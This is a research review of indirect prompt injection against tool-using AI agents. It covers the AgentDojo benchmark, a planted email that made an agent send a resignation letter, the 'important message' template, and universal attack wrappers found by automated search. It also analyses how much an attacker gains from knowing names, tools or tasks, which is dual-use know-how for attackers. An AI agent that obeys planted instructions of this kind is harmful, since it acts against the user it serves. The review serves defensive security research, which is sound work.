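# How much an attacker must know about an AI agent's environment to manipulate it

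## What planted text can do to an agent, and what its author might know

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by calling tools, such as an email client, a calendar or a payment service, and reading what they return. Much of that content comes from other people. Anyone can send an email, write a product review or put up a web page, and an outsider can plant instructions in any of these to make an agent that reads them act on the outsider's behalf. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or injection for short. The user is the victim of an injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user tries to get forbidden output from a model.

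The outsider usually has only partial information. They may not know whose agent will read the text, what the user will have asked for, which tools the agent has or which company's model runs it. A stranger with an email account can mount an attack that needs little of this information. If an attack needs all of it, only a well-informed attacker can mount one, and a defender gains a good deal by keeping the details private.

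### From a request to an action

Agents run in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, describes the steps. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The application, not the model, executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests another tool or gives its final answer. In Anthropic's interface, the tool result is sent in a labelled block inside a user message.

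A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, software therefore joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the earlier calls and their results into one sequence, with special markers where each part begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only those markers distinguish the parts; the model processes an email from a stranger through the same mechanism as an order from its user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the combined sequence a "unified input".

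Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The markers that label the source of text in a prompt are also weaker than they appear. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to measure which source the model attributed each token to. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 83% as reasoning without markers and 85% when markers labelled it as the user's. If style outweighs labels in this way, a model can treat a sentence in an email as a user's request because it reads like one.

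OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such attack. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI had trained a language model to search for prompt injections against it. This automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on the request, the agent read the planted email, which put the email's text in the same sequence as the user's request. At a later step, the agent treated the planted instruction as authoritative, sent the resignation and never wrote the out-of-office reply. The attack required no break-in because the agent could already send email.

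The email was in place before the user had asked for anything, which suggests that its author did not need to control the request. But the author had inside access. OpenAI's attacker could try each draft on a simulator and read the target's full reasoning and actions, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The case proves that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often a worse-informed attacker would succeed.

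### AgentDojo, the common test bed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulated environment behind much of the evidence, in which many cases can be run safely. It has four suites, each simulating a small workplace with its own tools, dummy data, user tasks and attack goals, which the benchmark calls "injection tasks". Every pairing of a user task with an attack goal from the same suite is a security case.

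| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Security cases, first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car rental) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transfers, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions of AgentDojo have more cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 for version 1.2.1, with all of the growth in Workspace, which now has 560. Some of the new cases come from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the US government's copy of the benchmark, whose added attack goals on mass data theft were merged into the original. Overall success rates on 629 cases and on 949 are therefore not quite comparable.

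The dummy data contain placeholders where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. AgentDojo defines an attack as a function that takes a goal and returns a text for each placeholder. The agent then works on the user task with tools that change the simulated mailbox or bank account. When it has finished, ordinary code inspects the final state to check, for example, whether the email has been sent or the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred such checks to a language model judge because a text that can hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

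The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of security cases in which the check finds the attack goal met. An attack that achieves only part of its goal counts as a failure. One Travel goal, to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal information, scored 0% against GPT-4o in 2024, although the agent often did one of the two. A model can also have a low ASR because it is bad at completing tasks. In the same tests, Command R+ had an ASR of about 1% but completed only 25% of user tasks with no attack present, whereas GPT-4o completed 69% and had an ASR of 48%. Repeated attempts can raise the ASR. In results from January 2025, CAISI attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five attack goals, and the average ASR rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

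The way AgentDojo places planted text bears directly on attacker knowledge. Each user task comes with the correct sequence of tool calls, which the benchmark's code uses to work out which tool outputs the agent will need to read. It then puts the planted text into placeholders there. *SecPO* (October 2026) still places each text in every location that the task selects. An AgentDojo score therefore applies to an attacker whose text is already where the agent will read it, and the chance of getting it there has to be estimated separately.

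The benchmark has other limitations. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that it covers only attacks within a single task, so it misses text that an agent saves to memory and acts on days later. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the planted text sometimes replaces something the user's task depends on, such as the bill the agent is supposed to pay. The agent then cannot finish the task even if it resists the attack, which distorts the measurement of usefulness under attack.

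### What an attacker may or may not know

"Environment knowledge" covers several separate things, and ignorance of each can spoil an attack in its own way.

- The names of the user and the model. A text that greets the wrong person, or addresses Claude when the agent runs on GPT, gives the agent a reason to treat it as meant for somebody else.
- The tools and their parameters. The text may ask for an action that no available tool can perform, or leave out a value that the tool requires, so that the call fails or the agent stops to ask.
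- The user task. The planted request may be so remote from the user's that the agent passes over it, or the run may never reach the decision that the attacker hoped to influence. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, take the second problem seriously. Their attacker might be a buyer in a refund dispute, who can foresee what kind of decision the evidence will feed into but does not know what the user will ask.
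- Stored data, such as file numbers, addresses and message IDs. A text that names a file which does not exist gives the tool nothing to act on. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public attack competition in which entrants saw the preceding conversation and knew the exact tool call to aim for. They concede that real attackers would have to find out details like email IDs by separate reconnaissance.
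- The entry point, meaning the place where the text gets into the agent's input. Text in a document that the agent never opens does nothing. *LivePI* (2026) lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, API responses and code repositories among the possibilities. Even within one source, not every field is open to outsiders: Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, an early benchmark, put planted text in the body of a review and left the name and rating fields alone.
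- The model and its defenses. Wording that works on one model may fail on another, and a filter may delete the text before the model reads it.
- The outcome of earlier tries. An attacker who never learns whether a text worked cannot tell which guess was wrong, and may go on sending one that has no chance.

Experiments bundle these items differently, so "no knowledge of the target" can mean different things. Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. They give every attacker the prompt templates, the tool-calling conventions and the full tool definitions, so even their less-informed attacker knows a great deal. They vary knowledge of the instance. One attacker knows the exact user task and the state of the environment, while another has only a sample of representative tasks. *AttriGuard*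 (2026) draws a much wider contrast, between an attacker without inside knowledge and one who knows the user task and the defenses and can watch the agent's inputs and outputs. If ASR differed between those two, we could not tell which piece of knowledge had caused the difference.

### Why the target may fill the gaps itself

An attacker's ignorance matters less if the agent already has the missing information. Hofer and colleagues formalize this argument. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's input is x = C(f, a), where f is the part that the attacker cannot change (the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's request), a is the planted text, and C is the operation that embeds a in an email or a document. The attacker looks for the text a that maximizes P(y | C(f, a)), the probability that the model produces a desired output y, such as agreement to send a certain email. That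 probability depends on f as well as a, so a can omit any information that y requires and f already contains.

f contains a lot of information. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and any developer instructions, and developers should make the tool descriptions extremely detailed. The model has therefore read a description of each tool before it reads a planted text, so an outsider can ask in plain words for an email to a certain address without knowing what the email tool is called. The sequence also includes the user's request, so a planted text can refer to "the task" even if its author doesn't know what the task is.

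An agent reaches most stored data through its tools rather than finding it in the sequence itself, and an attacker can refer to that data by description instead of by identifier. One AgentDojo goal is to obtain the security code in an email from a particular sender, which the attacker does not have but the agent can look up. CAISI used goals that involve the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, or everyone the user is meeting that day. Agents routinely resolve such descriptions for their users. AgentDojo's default system prompt includes the user's name and employer, and an instruction to use tools to clear up ambiguities. Other goals in the benchmark require more knowledge, such as one that identifies a file to delete by its ID number, which a stranger would have to learn or guess.

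An agent cannot look up every detail that an attack leaves out. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 generate attack instructions in 2024, about 30% lacked details that the tool needed. Their example is an order to sell 50 units of Bitcoin that did not specify which currency to sell for. Nothing in the user's account settles that choice, so the agent would have to ask. Zhan and colleagues filled in the missing details by hand, because a call that fails for this reason does not show whether the agent can resist an attack. A later evaluation had the same problem. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a set of trials with an attack success rate of zero under the default prompt, and inspection showed that the agents had often put off financial actions because the instructions were underspecified.

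Some agents also start without all their tools loaded. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes a setup for large tool collections in which the model starts with only a search function and a few common tools, and loads other definitions when it needs them. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes the same for GPT-5.4 and later models. Planted text can still call for an action whose tool is not loaded, but the agent must then search for the tool, and the attack can fail at that step. A stricter arrangement limits the agent to the tools it chooses for the user's task before reading any outside content. In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack.

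Hofer and colleagues offer the argument only as a partial explanation of why some texts keep working on tasks they were not written for. It is best treated as a hypothesis that experiments can test. If it is right, hiding tool names and file numbers from an attacker should lower the attack's success rate only a little, provided that the goal can be put in ordinary words and the agent has access to the right tool. Hiding the entry point should lower it much more, because the agent can't fill in the missing details of a text it never reads. Not knowing the model should also lower it, since a complete list of tools doesn't make a wary model more likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

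## What names and tool details add to an attack

Names are the easiest facts to test because an experimenter can change one name in a planted text and leave the rest alone. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in 2024 with their most effective attack, the "important message". It is written as a note from the user telling the model to pursue the attacker's goal before returning to the original task. By default, the note includes the real names of the user and the model, so most scores for this attack on their AgentDojo benchmark apply to an attacker who knows both. For the experiment, they replaced the names with neutral words ("the user", "the model") or with wrong names.

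*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with other attack goals. Its planted texts told a banking agent to email the user's personal data, such as an account balance or a password, to an outsider. Both studies tested GPT-4o.

| Names in the planted text | ASR, AgentDojo's own goals (2024) | ASR, data-leak goals (2025) |
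|---|---|---|
| None (generic text) | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In the 2024 results, a wrong name halved the attack's success rate, while two correct names raised it by only 1.9 points. Much of this is probably because AgentDojo's system prompt gives the agent the user's name. A note signed with a different name contradicts that prompt. A note signed "the user" is already consistent with it, and using the correct name only repeats what the agent has read. The system prompt does not name the model, so GPT-4o presumably knew from its training that it was not Claude.

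An attack's phrasing matters far more than the names in it. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried the same goals in three other phrasings, including a bare to-do item and an order to ignore previous instructions. Those succeeded in 4% to 6% of cases, against 45.8% for the important message with no names in it. The better phrasing therefore raised success by about 40 percentage points without requiring any information about the target. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* offers a reason. It wrapped one data-theft command in 212 different templates and used probes to measure how strongly the model registered each as the user's own words. Attack success rose from 2% for the least user-like group to 70% for the most user-like, and simply stating that the text came from the user made it register as more user-like. A wrong name may have the opposite effect, which would fit the 2024 drop, but that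 link is conjecture.

### When a guess pays

An attacker who is unsure of a name can guess it or leave it out. Let G be the success rate of the generic text, R the rate with the right name and W the rate with a wrong one. If the guess is right with probability p, the attacker can expect a success rate of pR + (1 − p)W. As long as R is larger than W, this beats the generic text when

p > (G − W) / (R − W).

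In the 2024 results, the threshold for the user's name is (45.8 − 23.2) / (46.1 − 23.2), so an attacker must be about 99% sure of the name before including it helps. At 90% sure, including it gives an expected success rate of 43.8%, two points below the generic text. Naming the model never helps in those results, because even the right model name scored a point lower than no name. The 2025 thresholds are much lower, about 34% for the user's name and 50% for the model's.

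How sure an attacker can be of the user's name depends on the channel. An attacker who emails a person's work address can often read the name from the address, while one who plants text in a product review can't know whose agent will read it. By the 2024 figures, this difference hardly matters, because the emailer gains only 0.3 points by using the name and the reviewer loses nothing by writing "the user".

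An attacker who knows the user's name gains only 1.6 points by also naming the model correctly (47.7%, against 46.1% for the user's name alone). Debenedetti and colleagues did not test a correct user name with a wrong model name. If the wrong model name lowered the score by the same 22 points there, a guess at the model would have to be right more than about 93% of the time to raise the attacker's average score.

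### Whether the gains are real

With 629 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 47.7% is plus or minus 3.9 points. For the difference between two such rates, measured independently, it is about plus or minus 5.5 points. The changes from adding correct names are all well below that, including the 1.9-point gain, which is 12 cases. The 22.6-point loss from a wrong user name is 142 cases, far too many to be due to chance.

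This treats the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same cases. A paired analysis would be more precise because it counts the cases in which the outcome changed. Twelve cases that all changed from failure to success would be strong evidence that names help. Sixty changes in the attacker's favor and 48 against would produce the same 12-case gain but could easily be luck. The published table gives only the totals, so we can't tell which happened.

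The advice not to guess still holds despite this uncertainty. Even if the right user name added 5.8 points, the top of the plausible range, the threshold would fall from 99% to about 80%, which is still too high for a casual guess.

The 2025 thresholds are much less certain. Alizadeh and colleagues do not give the number of cases behind their name comparison, but their main test paired 16 user tasks with four goals, making 64 cases of 1.56 percentage points each. They report changes of 1.59 points for a wrong name, 1.56 for the right model and 3.11 for the right user, which look like one, one and two cases (the 4.1 points for both names together do not match a whole number of cases). With 64 cases, the confidence interval around 12.7% is roughly eight points either way. If the wrong user name had left the number of successful attacks unchanged instead of reducing it by one, the break-even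 probability would drop from 34% to zero.

Alizadeh and colleagues say that accurate names can "substantially increase efficacy", but they have too little data to support that claim. In another of their tables, what appears to be the same attack with both names filled in has a 7.8% success rate against GPT-4o without defenses, less than half the 16.8% in the name comparison. The data also can't show that wrong names have become harmless. If a wrong name halved the success rate, as in 2024, about eight successes would become four, and a test of this size would often fail to detect that change.

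Comparing rates from different test runs is riskier still. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests that the UK government publishes, includes a new implementation of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark. In June 2025 the important message succeeded in 31.4% of cases there, compared with 47.7% in the original against the same version of GPT-4o. The gap is more than eight times the gain from using the right names. But the new implementation uses the larger task set, which has about 320 extra cases. If the attack had failed in all of them, the original 300 successes would come to about 32% of the total. The added cases alone could account for the gap, so only a comparison on the same cases can show how much the right names add.

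### Naming the agent's tools

Another AgentDojo template, "tool knowledge", additionally discloses the tools available to the agent, according to *AttriGuard*. If knowing the tools' names were a large advantage, this template should beat the important message. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ran both as baselines for their own automated attack in *Learning to Inject*. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

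| Model | Important message | Tool knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% (21.0–26.4) | 15.5% (13.3–17.9) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% (6.5–9.9) | 4.6% (3.5–6.2) |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% (20.3–25.6) | 11.9% (10.0–14.1) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.2% (17.8–22.9) | 20.5% (18.0–23.1) |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.2% (0.7–2.1) | 0.6% (0.3–1.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4% (1.5–7.9) | 5.7% (2.8–10.6) |

The tool-naming text did clearly worse on three models, and on the other three the intervals overlap. It appeared to do better only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about eight successful attacks against five. Chen and colleagues ran that model on only 144 banking cases, compared with all 949 cases for the other models. They also ran it through a service that added its own filter, so the results reflect the filter as well as the model.

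The two templates differ in more than one respect, so comparing them doesn't show that knowing the tools hurts an attacker. A text that spells out tools is longer, and a model trained to resist injections may be more likely to reject it. The text may also commit the agent to one way of reaching the goal when the agent would have found a better one. Any of these differences could cancel out a real benefit from the tool names.

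Completion rates for the user's task suggest that the extra text failed in different ways on different models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell and completion also dropped, from 27% under the important message to 20% under the tool-naming text, so the agent may have become confused. On GPT-4o mini, attack success halved while completion rose from 39% to 55%, so the agent seems more likely to have ignored the planted text and continued the user's task.

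A clean test would keep a text fixed except for one phrase, which would give the correct tool name, a wrong tool name or a plain description of the action. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) comes closest. It studies texts that make an agent record its session with a logging tool, and splits them into a trigger, a "tool binding" that ties the instruction to the tool, a justification and pressure to act. On GPT-4o, tool binding alone succeeded in 12.4% of cases, and adding a trigger and pressure raised that to 62.4%. These are the best results among several wordings of each combination, so they overstate how well a typical wording works. The wording around the tool name clearly matters, but every combination includes the tool binding, so the experiment doesn't show how the attack would do without it.

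Hofer and colleagues cannot put a price on this knowledge either, because all their attackers have it.

The template comparison also doesn't test the most likely way for ignorance of the tools to hurt an attacker, which is asking for something the agent has no tool to do. AgentDojo takes its attack goals from the same suite as the user tasks, so the agent nearly always has a tool that can do what the injected text asks. A real outsider might ask for a bank transfer from an agent that can only read email. The experiments so far bear only on whether an attacker needs to know what the payment function is called, not on whether they need to know that the agent can send money. The results are consistent with the idea that an agent can match a plainly worded goal to the right tool by itself.

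### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied only a name or only a tool detail on a model released in 2026. The results above come from older models, and all the evidence on names comes from GPT-4o, released in 2024. Newer models may respond differently to a wrong name, and a correct name may have no effect on them.

Researchers have run controlled tests of this kind on other features. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) changed the style of an injected instruction, for example by adding an order to ignore earlier instructions, and kept the rest of the input byte-for-byte identical. It ran each version five times. Most wording changes had almost no effect, though results shifted considerably in a few cases. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) varied the grammatical person of a planted text and its position in a document. The share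 of texts that succeeded ranged from about 60% at the bottom of the document to 73% at the top. Researchers could easily use either design to test the effect of changing a name.

The usual AgentDojo attacks now succeed too rarely to test how much names matter. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran attacks with fixed goals on six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On AgentDojo, between 0% and 2.2% of single attempts succeeded. If the generic text works 1% of the time and a wrong name halves that, an experiment would need about 4,700 cases per condition, roughly five times the size of the benchmark, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a gain proportionally as small as the one from right names in 2024 would take close to a million cases per condition.

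A new experiment on names would need an attack that still works. In *On Task, Off Track*, attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's task succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4% of single attempts on the same six models. At a success rate near 16%, a few hundred cases per condition would be enough to show whether a wrong name still halves it.

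## Reusing one text on unseen tasks and domains

An attacker who doesn't know the user's name can leave it out. Not knowing the user's request is a bigger handicap, because the planted text has to draw the agent away from that request or add something to it. The attacker may not even know what kind of agent will read the text. Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, observes that agents with different system prompts, tools and requests may all load the same web page. An attacker can therefore write one text that works in many situations. How useful such a text is depends on how much less often it succeeds than a text written for one situation, and on how well it works in situations the attacker never tested.

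### One context or many

In the notation introduced earlier, a single-task attack starts from one known f, the part of the agent's input that the attacker can't change, and one desired output y. It looks for the planted text

a* = argmax over a of P(y | C(f, a)).

This attacker knows a great deal. To construct f, Hofer put harmless marker strings wherever an outsider could write, ran the agent on the user task, noted which marker the agent encountered first, and saved the conversation up to that point. The search then used the exact conversation that the planted text would interrupt.

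A universal attack starts from a sample of k contexts, f₁ to fₖ, each with its own desired output. It looks for one text that maximizes the total:

a* = argmax over a of [P(y₁ | C(f₁, a)) + … + P(yₖ | C(fₖ, a))].

If an attacker reused exactly the same text everywhere, that text would have to make the agent send an email in one context and make a bank transfer in another. Hofer and colleagues therefore fix only a wrapper, which consists of one passage before the attack goal and one after it. They use a search to optimize the wrapper and insert a different goal for each case.

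Knowing the context can't hurt an attacker who searches perfectly, because a search for the best text in that context could always return the universal text. If a universal text ties or beats a single-task text in an experiment, either the single-task search missed better texts or the result is due to chance.

The total also doesn't show how success varies between contexts. A wrapper that works 90% of the time in nine contexts and never in nine others gets the same total as one that works 45% of the time in all eighteen. And the total covers only contexts the attacker has collected, whereas the real attack happens in a context the attacker hasn't seen. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of development and measure success on those.

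In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) defined a universal trigger as a wrapper that makes a model carry out any inserted instruction inside any prompt. Their attacker did not know what task the application was performing or how it would combine the planted text with the rest of its input. With full access to the target model's internals, they optimized 20-token wrappers over a pool of about a million possible prompts and about 50,000 instructions. On 100 prompts and instructions not used in the optimization, the wrappers succeeded 91% of the time on average across four open models. That was at least twice the rate of the best of 12 handwritten triggers.

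This test favored the attacker. The same generator produced the training and test prompts, so the test prompts were new but similar to those used in training. The models also only had to write text, such as an answer to the planted question instead of a translation, and a language model judged whether they did. To manipulate an agent, an attacker has to make it call the right tool with the right arguments.

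### A red-team exercise on held-out tasks

In January 2025, CAISI published one of the first tests of this kind on an agent with tools. The target was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which resisted existing attacks better than most models. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite. On held-out Workspace tasks, the strongest older attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also succeeded outside Workspace, in the Travel, Slack and Banking suites.

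The jump from 11% to 81% shows how much a skilled team gains by developing its attacks against a particular model, rather than how much it gains by knowing more about the environment. AgentDojo's older attacks are fixed templates, so neither the old text nor the new one drew on knowledge of the held-out request.

Knowing every held-out request could have raised the attacker's 81% success rate by at most 19 percentage points, because no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time. The transfer ratio (the success rate of an attack built without knowledge of the target, divided by that of one built with it) is therefore at least 0.81. Few experiments give such a high lower bound, because few attacks succeed so often.

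The 81% comes from the best of several new attacks, so it is slightly inflated if the team chose that attack by its score on the held-out tasks. The random split separated only user tasks, so the team could see the attack goals while developing its wording. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment. The exercise supports this for an attacker who doesn't know the user's request and, to a lesser degree, for one who doesn't know the workplace. It doesn't cover an attacker who can't test on the model.

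Human entrants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran also found strategies that worked on several of its scenarios and on more than one family of models.

### Universal and single-task attacks compared

The exercise had no attacks tailored to individual test cases, so it could not measure what tailoring adds. Hofer and colleagues compared tailored and universal attacks in June 2026. They paired five user tasks with four attack goals in each AgentDojo suite, giving 20 pairs per suite and 80 in all. For the universal attack, they used 18 training pairs, six each from Workspace, Banking and Slack, and none from Travel.

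The more successful method was a search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). One language model, the attack writer, proposes several texts. The target agent reads each one, and a second model scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10 for how far it seems to follow the attacker. The search keeps the best candidates, and the attack writer revises them using the agent's responses and tool calls. In single-task mode, the attack writer receives the conversation it is trying to hijack. In universal mode, it writes a wrapper and receives only average results over the 18 training pairs.

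The team ran each search four times and tried every resulting text six times. The single-task attack therefore used 320 texts, four for each pair, while the universal attack used the same four wrappers on all 80 pairs. Each attack had 1,920 test runs per target. The team also repeated the experiment with a weaker attack writer, GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5.

| Target | Attack writer | Single-task ASR | Universal ASR | Universal ÷ single-task |
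|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 mini | 36.6% | 10.7% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.14 |

With the stronger attack writer, knowing the exact task and conversation brought no measurable advantage against either Qwen3-4B, a small open model, or GPT-5, which was far harder to attack. The universal attack also took much less search time overall. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours and a universal one about 2.4, but covering the 80 pairs took roughly 190 hours of single-task search and 10 of universal search.

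The universal figures are less precise than you would expect from 1,920 runs, because they depend on only four wrappers. If one wrapper had failed completely on Qwen3-4B and the other three had matched the average, the score would have been 34% instead of 45%. Despite the tie, the true rates could differ by several points in either direction.

A perfect single-task search would do at least as well as a universal one, so the tie also reflects how well the search worked. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimizing over many tasks helps the search move past texts that no small change improves, even though better texts exist. Errors by the scoring model are another possible explanation. On Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attempts it judged successful achieved the goal. A single-task search ended as soon as a text passed the scoring threshold, so it often stopped at a false success. A universal wrapper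 had to pass on 80% of the training pairs before the search ended early, so a lucky score was much less likely to end the search. On either explanation, the experiment shows that this search gained nothing from knowing the task, though a better search might.

AutoInject, another automated attack, which Chen and colleagues introduced in February 2026, gives some reason to think the tie isn't specific to TAP. It trains a small language model to write a short suffix for one pair at a time. On the same 80 pairs, it reached 42.5% against Qwen3-4B, slightly below the universal wrappers. The comparison is loose, though, because AutoInject used a much smaller model to write its attacks.

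The results were very different when GPT-5 mini wrote the attacks. Knowing the task raised the success rate on Qwen3-4B by 26 points, and the universal attack succeeded less than a third as often as the single-task attacks. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the weaker model finds solutions that work on individual tasks but fail elsewhere. GPT-5 mini also refused to write attacks more often, and with only four wrappers, a single refusal would remove a quarter of the score. But one refusal can't explain the gap, because even if one wrapper had been useless, the other three would have averaged only about 14%.

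The value of environment knowledge therefore depends on how capable the attacker is. Only weaker attack writers needed the task details. Hiding those details would mostly hamper less capable attackers, a group that shrinks as better models become widely available.

On GPT-5 the two attacks had nearly equal success rates, but the universal attack succeeded on more pairs. It broke 30% of them (24 pairs) at least once in four attempts, compared with about 14% (11 pairs) for the single-task attack. On the pairs it broke, however, it succeeded only about half as often as the single-task attack did on the pairs that attack broke. The single-task pattern would better suit an attacker who needs one particular agent to obey, while the universal pattern would better suit one who sends texts to many agents and needs only some of them to fail.

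### How much of the test was new

The 45.2% and 4.7% are averages over all 80 test pairs, many of which were not new to the attack. According to the task lists in Hofer's thesis, an earlier version of the study, the 80 include all 18 training pairs. The following breakdown is based on counts from those lists.

| What the universal search had already seen | Test pairs |
|---|---|
| The same user task with the same goal | 18 |
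| The user task, with other goals | 18 |
| The goal, with other user tasks | 12 |
| Neither, but other tasks from the same suite | 12 |
| Nothing from the suite (Travel) | 20 |

Of the 80 pairs, 48 contain a user task or a goal from training, and the other 32 contain neither. If the wrappers had only fitted the training pairs, success should have been highest on those pairs and lower on the rest.

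On Qwen3-4B, however, Hofer and colleagues report very little decline from familiar pairs to Travel. TAP's success rate on Travel averaged about 21% across the two models it ran on. It scored zero there against GPT-5, so its rate on Qwen3-4B must have been about 42%, compared with 45.2% overall. The wrappers worked almost as well in Travel even though its hotel and flight data had appeared nowhere in training.

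On GPT-5, success held steady or rose on new combinations within the three training suites. Each row of the table contains different tasks, so the rise may mean only that the new tasks were easier. But the finding does rule out the simplest concern, that combinations seen in training inflated the result.

In the travel suite, none of the four wrappers' 480 attempts against GPT-5 succeeded. The overall success rate was 4.7%, which implies a rate of about 6.3% on the other 60 pairs. At that rate, 480 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. Hofer and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the training domains rather than to particular tasks. Travel is also harder to attack in general, so some of the drop may be unrelated to transfer.

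The two targets may differ because different kinds of text worked on them. Blunt claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B, and these read much the same in a hotel review as in a bank statement. Such claims mostly failed on GPT-5, and the texts that worked on it fitted the surrounding documents and tasks. Texts of that kind are likely to lose more of their effect when the documents and tasks change.

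Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's internals to choose individual tokens and produces strings that look like noise. Its universal version reached 24.1% on Qwen3-4B, against 23.0% for the single-task version, but its success fell more steeply than TAP's as the test cases became less like the training set. Readable wrappers seem to depend less on the exact tokens around them.

### Unknown requests and unknown sites

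Switching to a different suite changes the user's request, the data and the tools together. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) instead separated changes in the request from changes in the site. It used GCG to optimize text hidden in a page's code, and attacked a web-browsing agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

In one experiment, the attacker knew the site but not the request. For each of five real websites, researchers optimized a text over 25 different requests and tested it on 200 others. The text triggered the attacker's intended action at least 83% of the time on every site. Many of the failures involved requests with one obvious correct action, such as clicking a named logo. The agent was already so likely to take that action that the planted text could not change its choice. An attacker who knew the request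 could avoid such cases.

In the other experiment, the attacker did not know the site. The planted text was an instruction for the agent to send the user's login details to an outsider. It appeared in a pop-up window, which a malicious browser extension could add to any login page. After the text was optimized on eight login pages, the attack obtained both the username and the password on seven of them. On eleven unseen login pages, it obtained both on three and at least one on six.

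The samples are small, but a gap between seven of eight and three of eleven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The two experiments used different goals and measures, so they don't show exactly how much each kind of ignorance reduces the attack's success. They do suggest that a new page disrupted this attack more than a new request did. Eight training pages may also have been too few, since the other experiment trained on 25 requests.

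### From one banking task to four suites

In a harder test of reuse, Chen and colleagues trained AutoInject suffixes against GPT-5 nano on the five Banking pairs where the attack had worked best. They trained each suffix on a single pair, which is single-task optimization in the formula above. They then appended the unchanged suffixes to attacks on eight other pairs, two from each suite.

A second test paired one Banking goal with each of the 16 user tasks in that suite. It compared the results with those of RL-Hammer, an earlier attack that trains a model on 114 Banking cases and then uses it to write a new text for each target.

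| Target model | AutoInject, one Banking goal | AutoInject, eight pairs from four suites | RL-Hammer, same eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% | 0.0% |

Only the task changes in the GPT-5 nano row, while in the other rows the model changes too. The fixed suffixes succeeded there in 10.0% of attempts (12 of 120). RL-Hammer reached 25.0%, succeeding on both Banking pairs and failing on all six pairs from other suites. Like the TAP wrappers on GPT-5, it worked only in the domains it had trained on. The AutoInject result shows some transfer from very little training, but from a low starting point.

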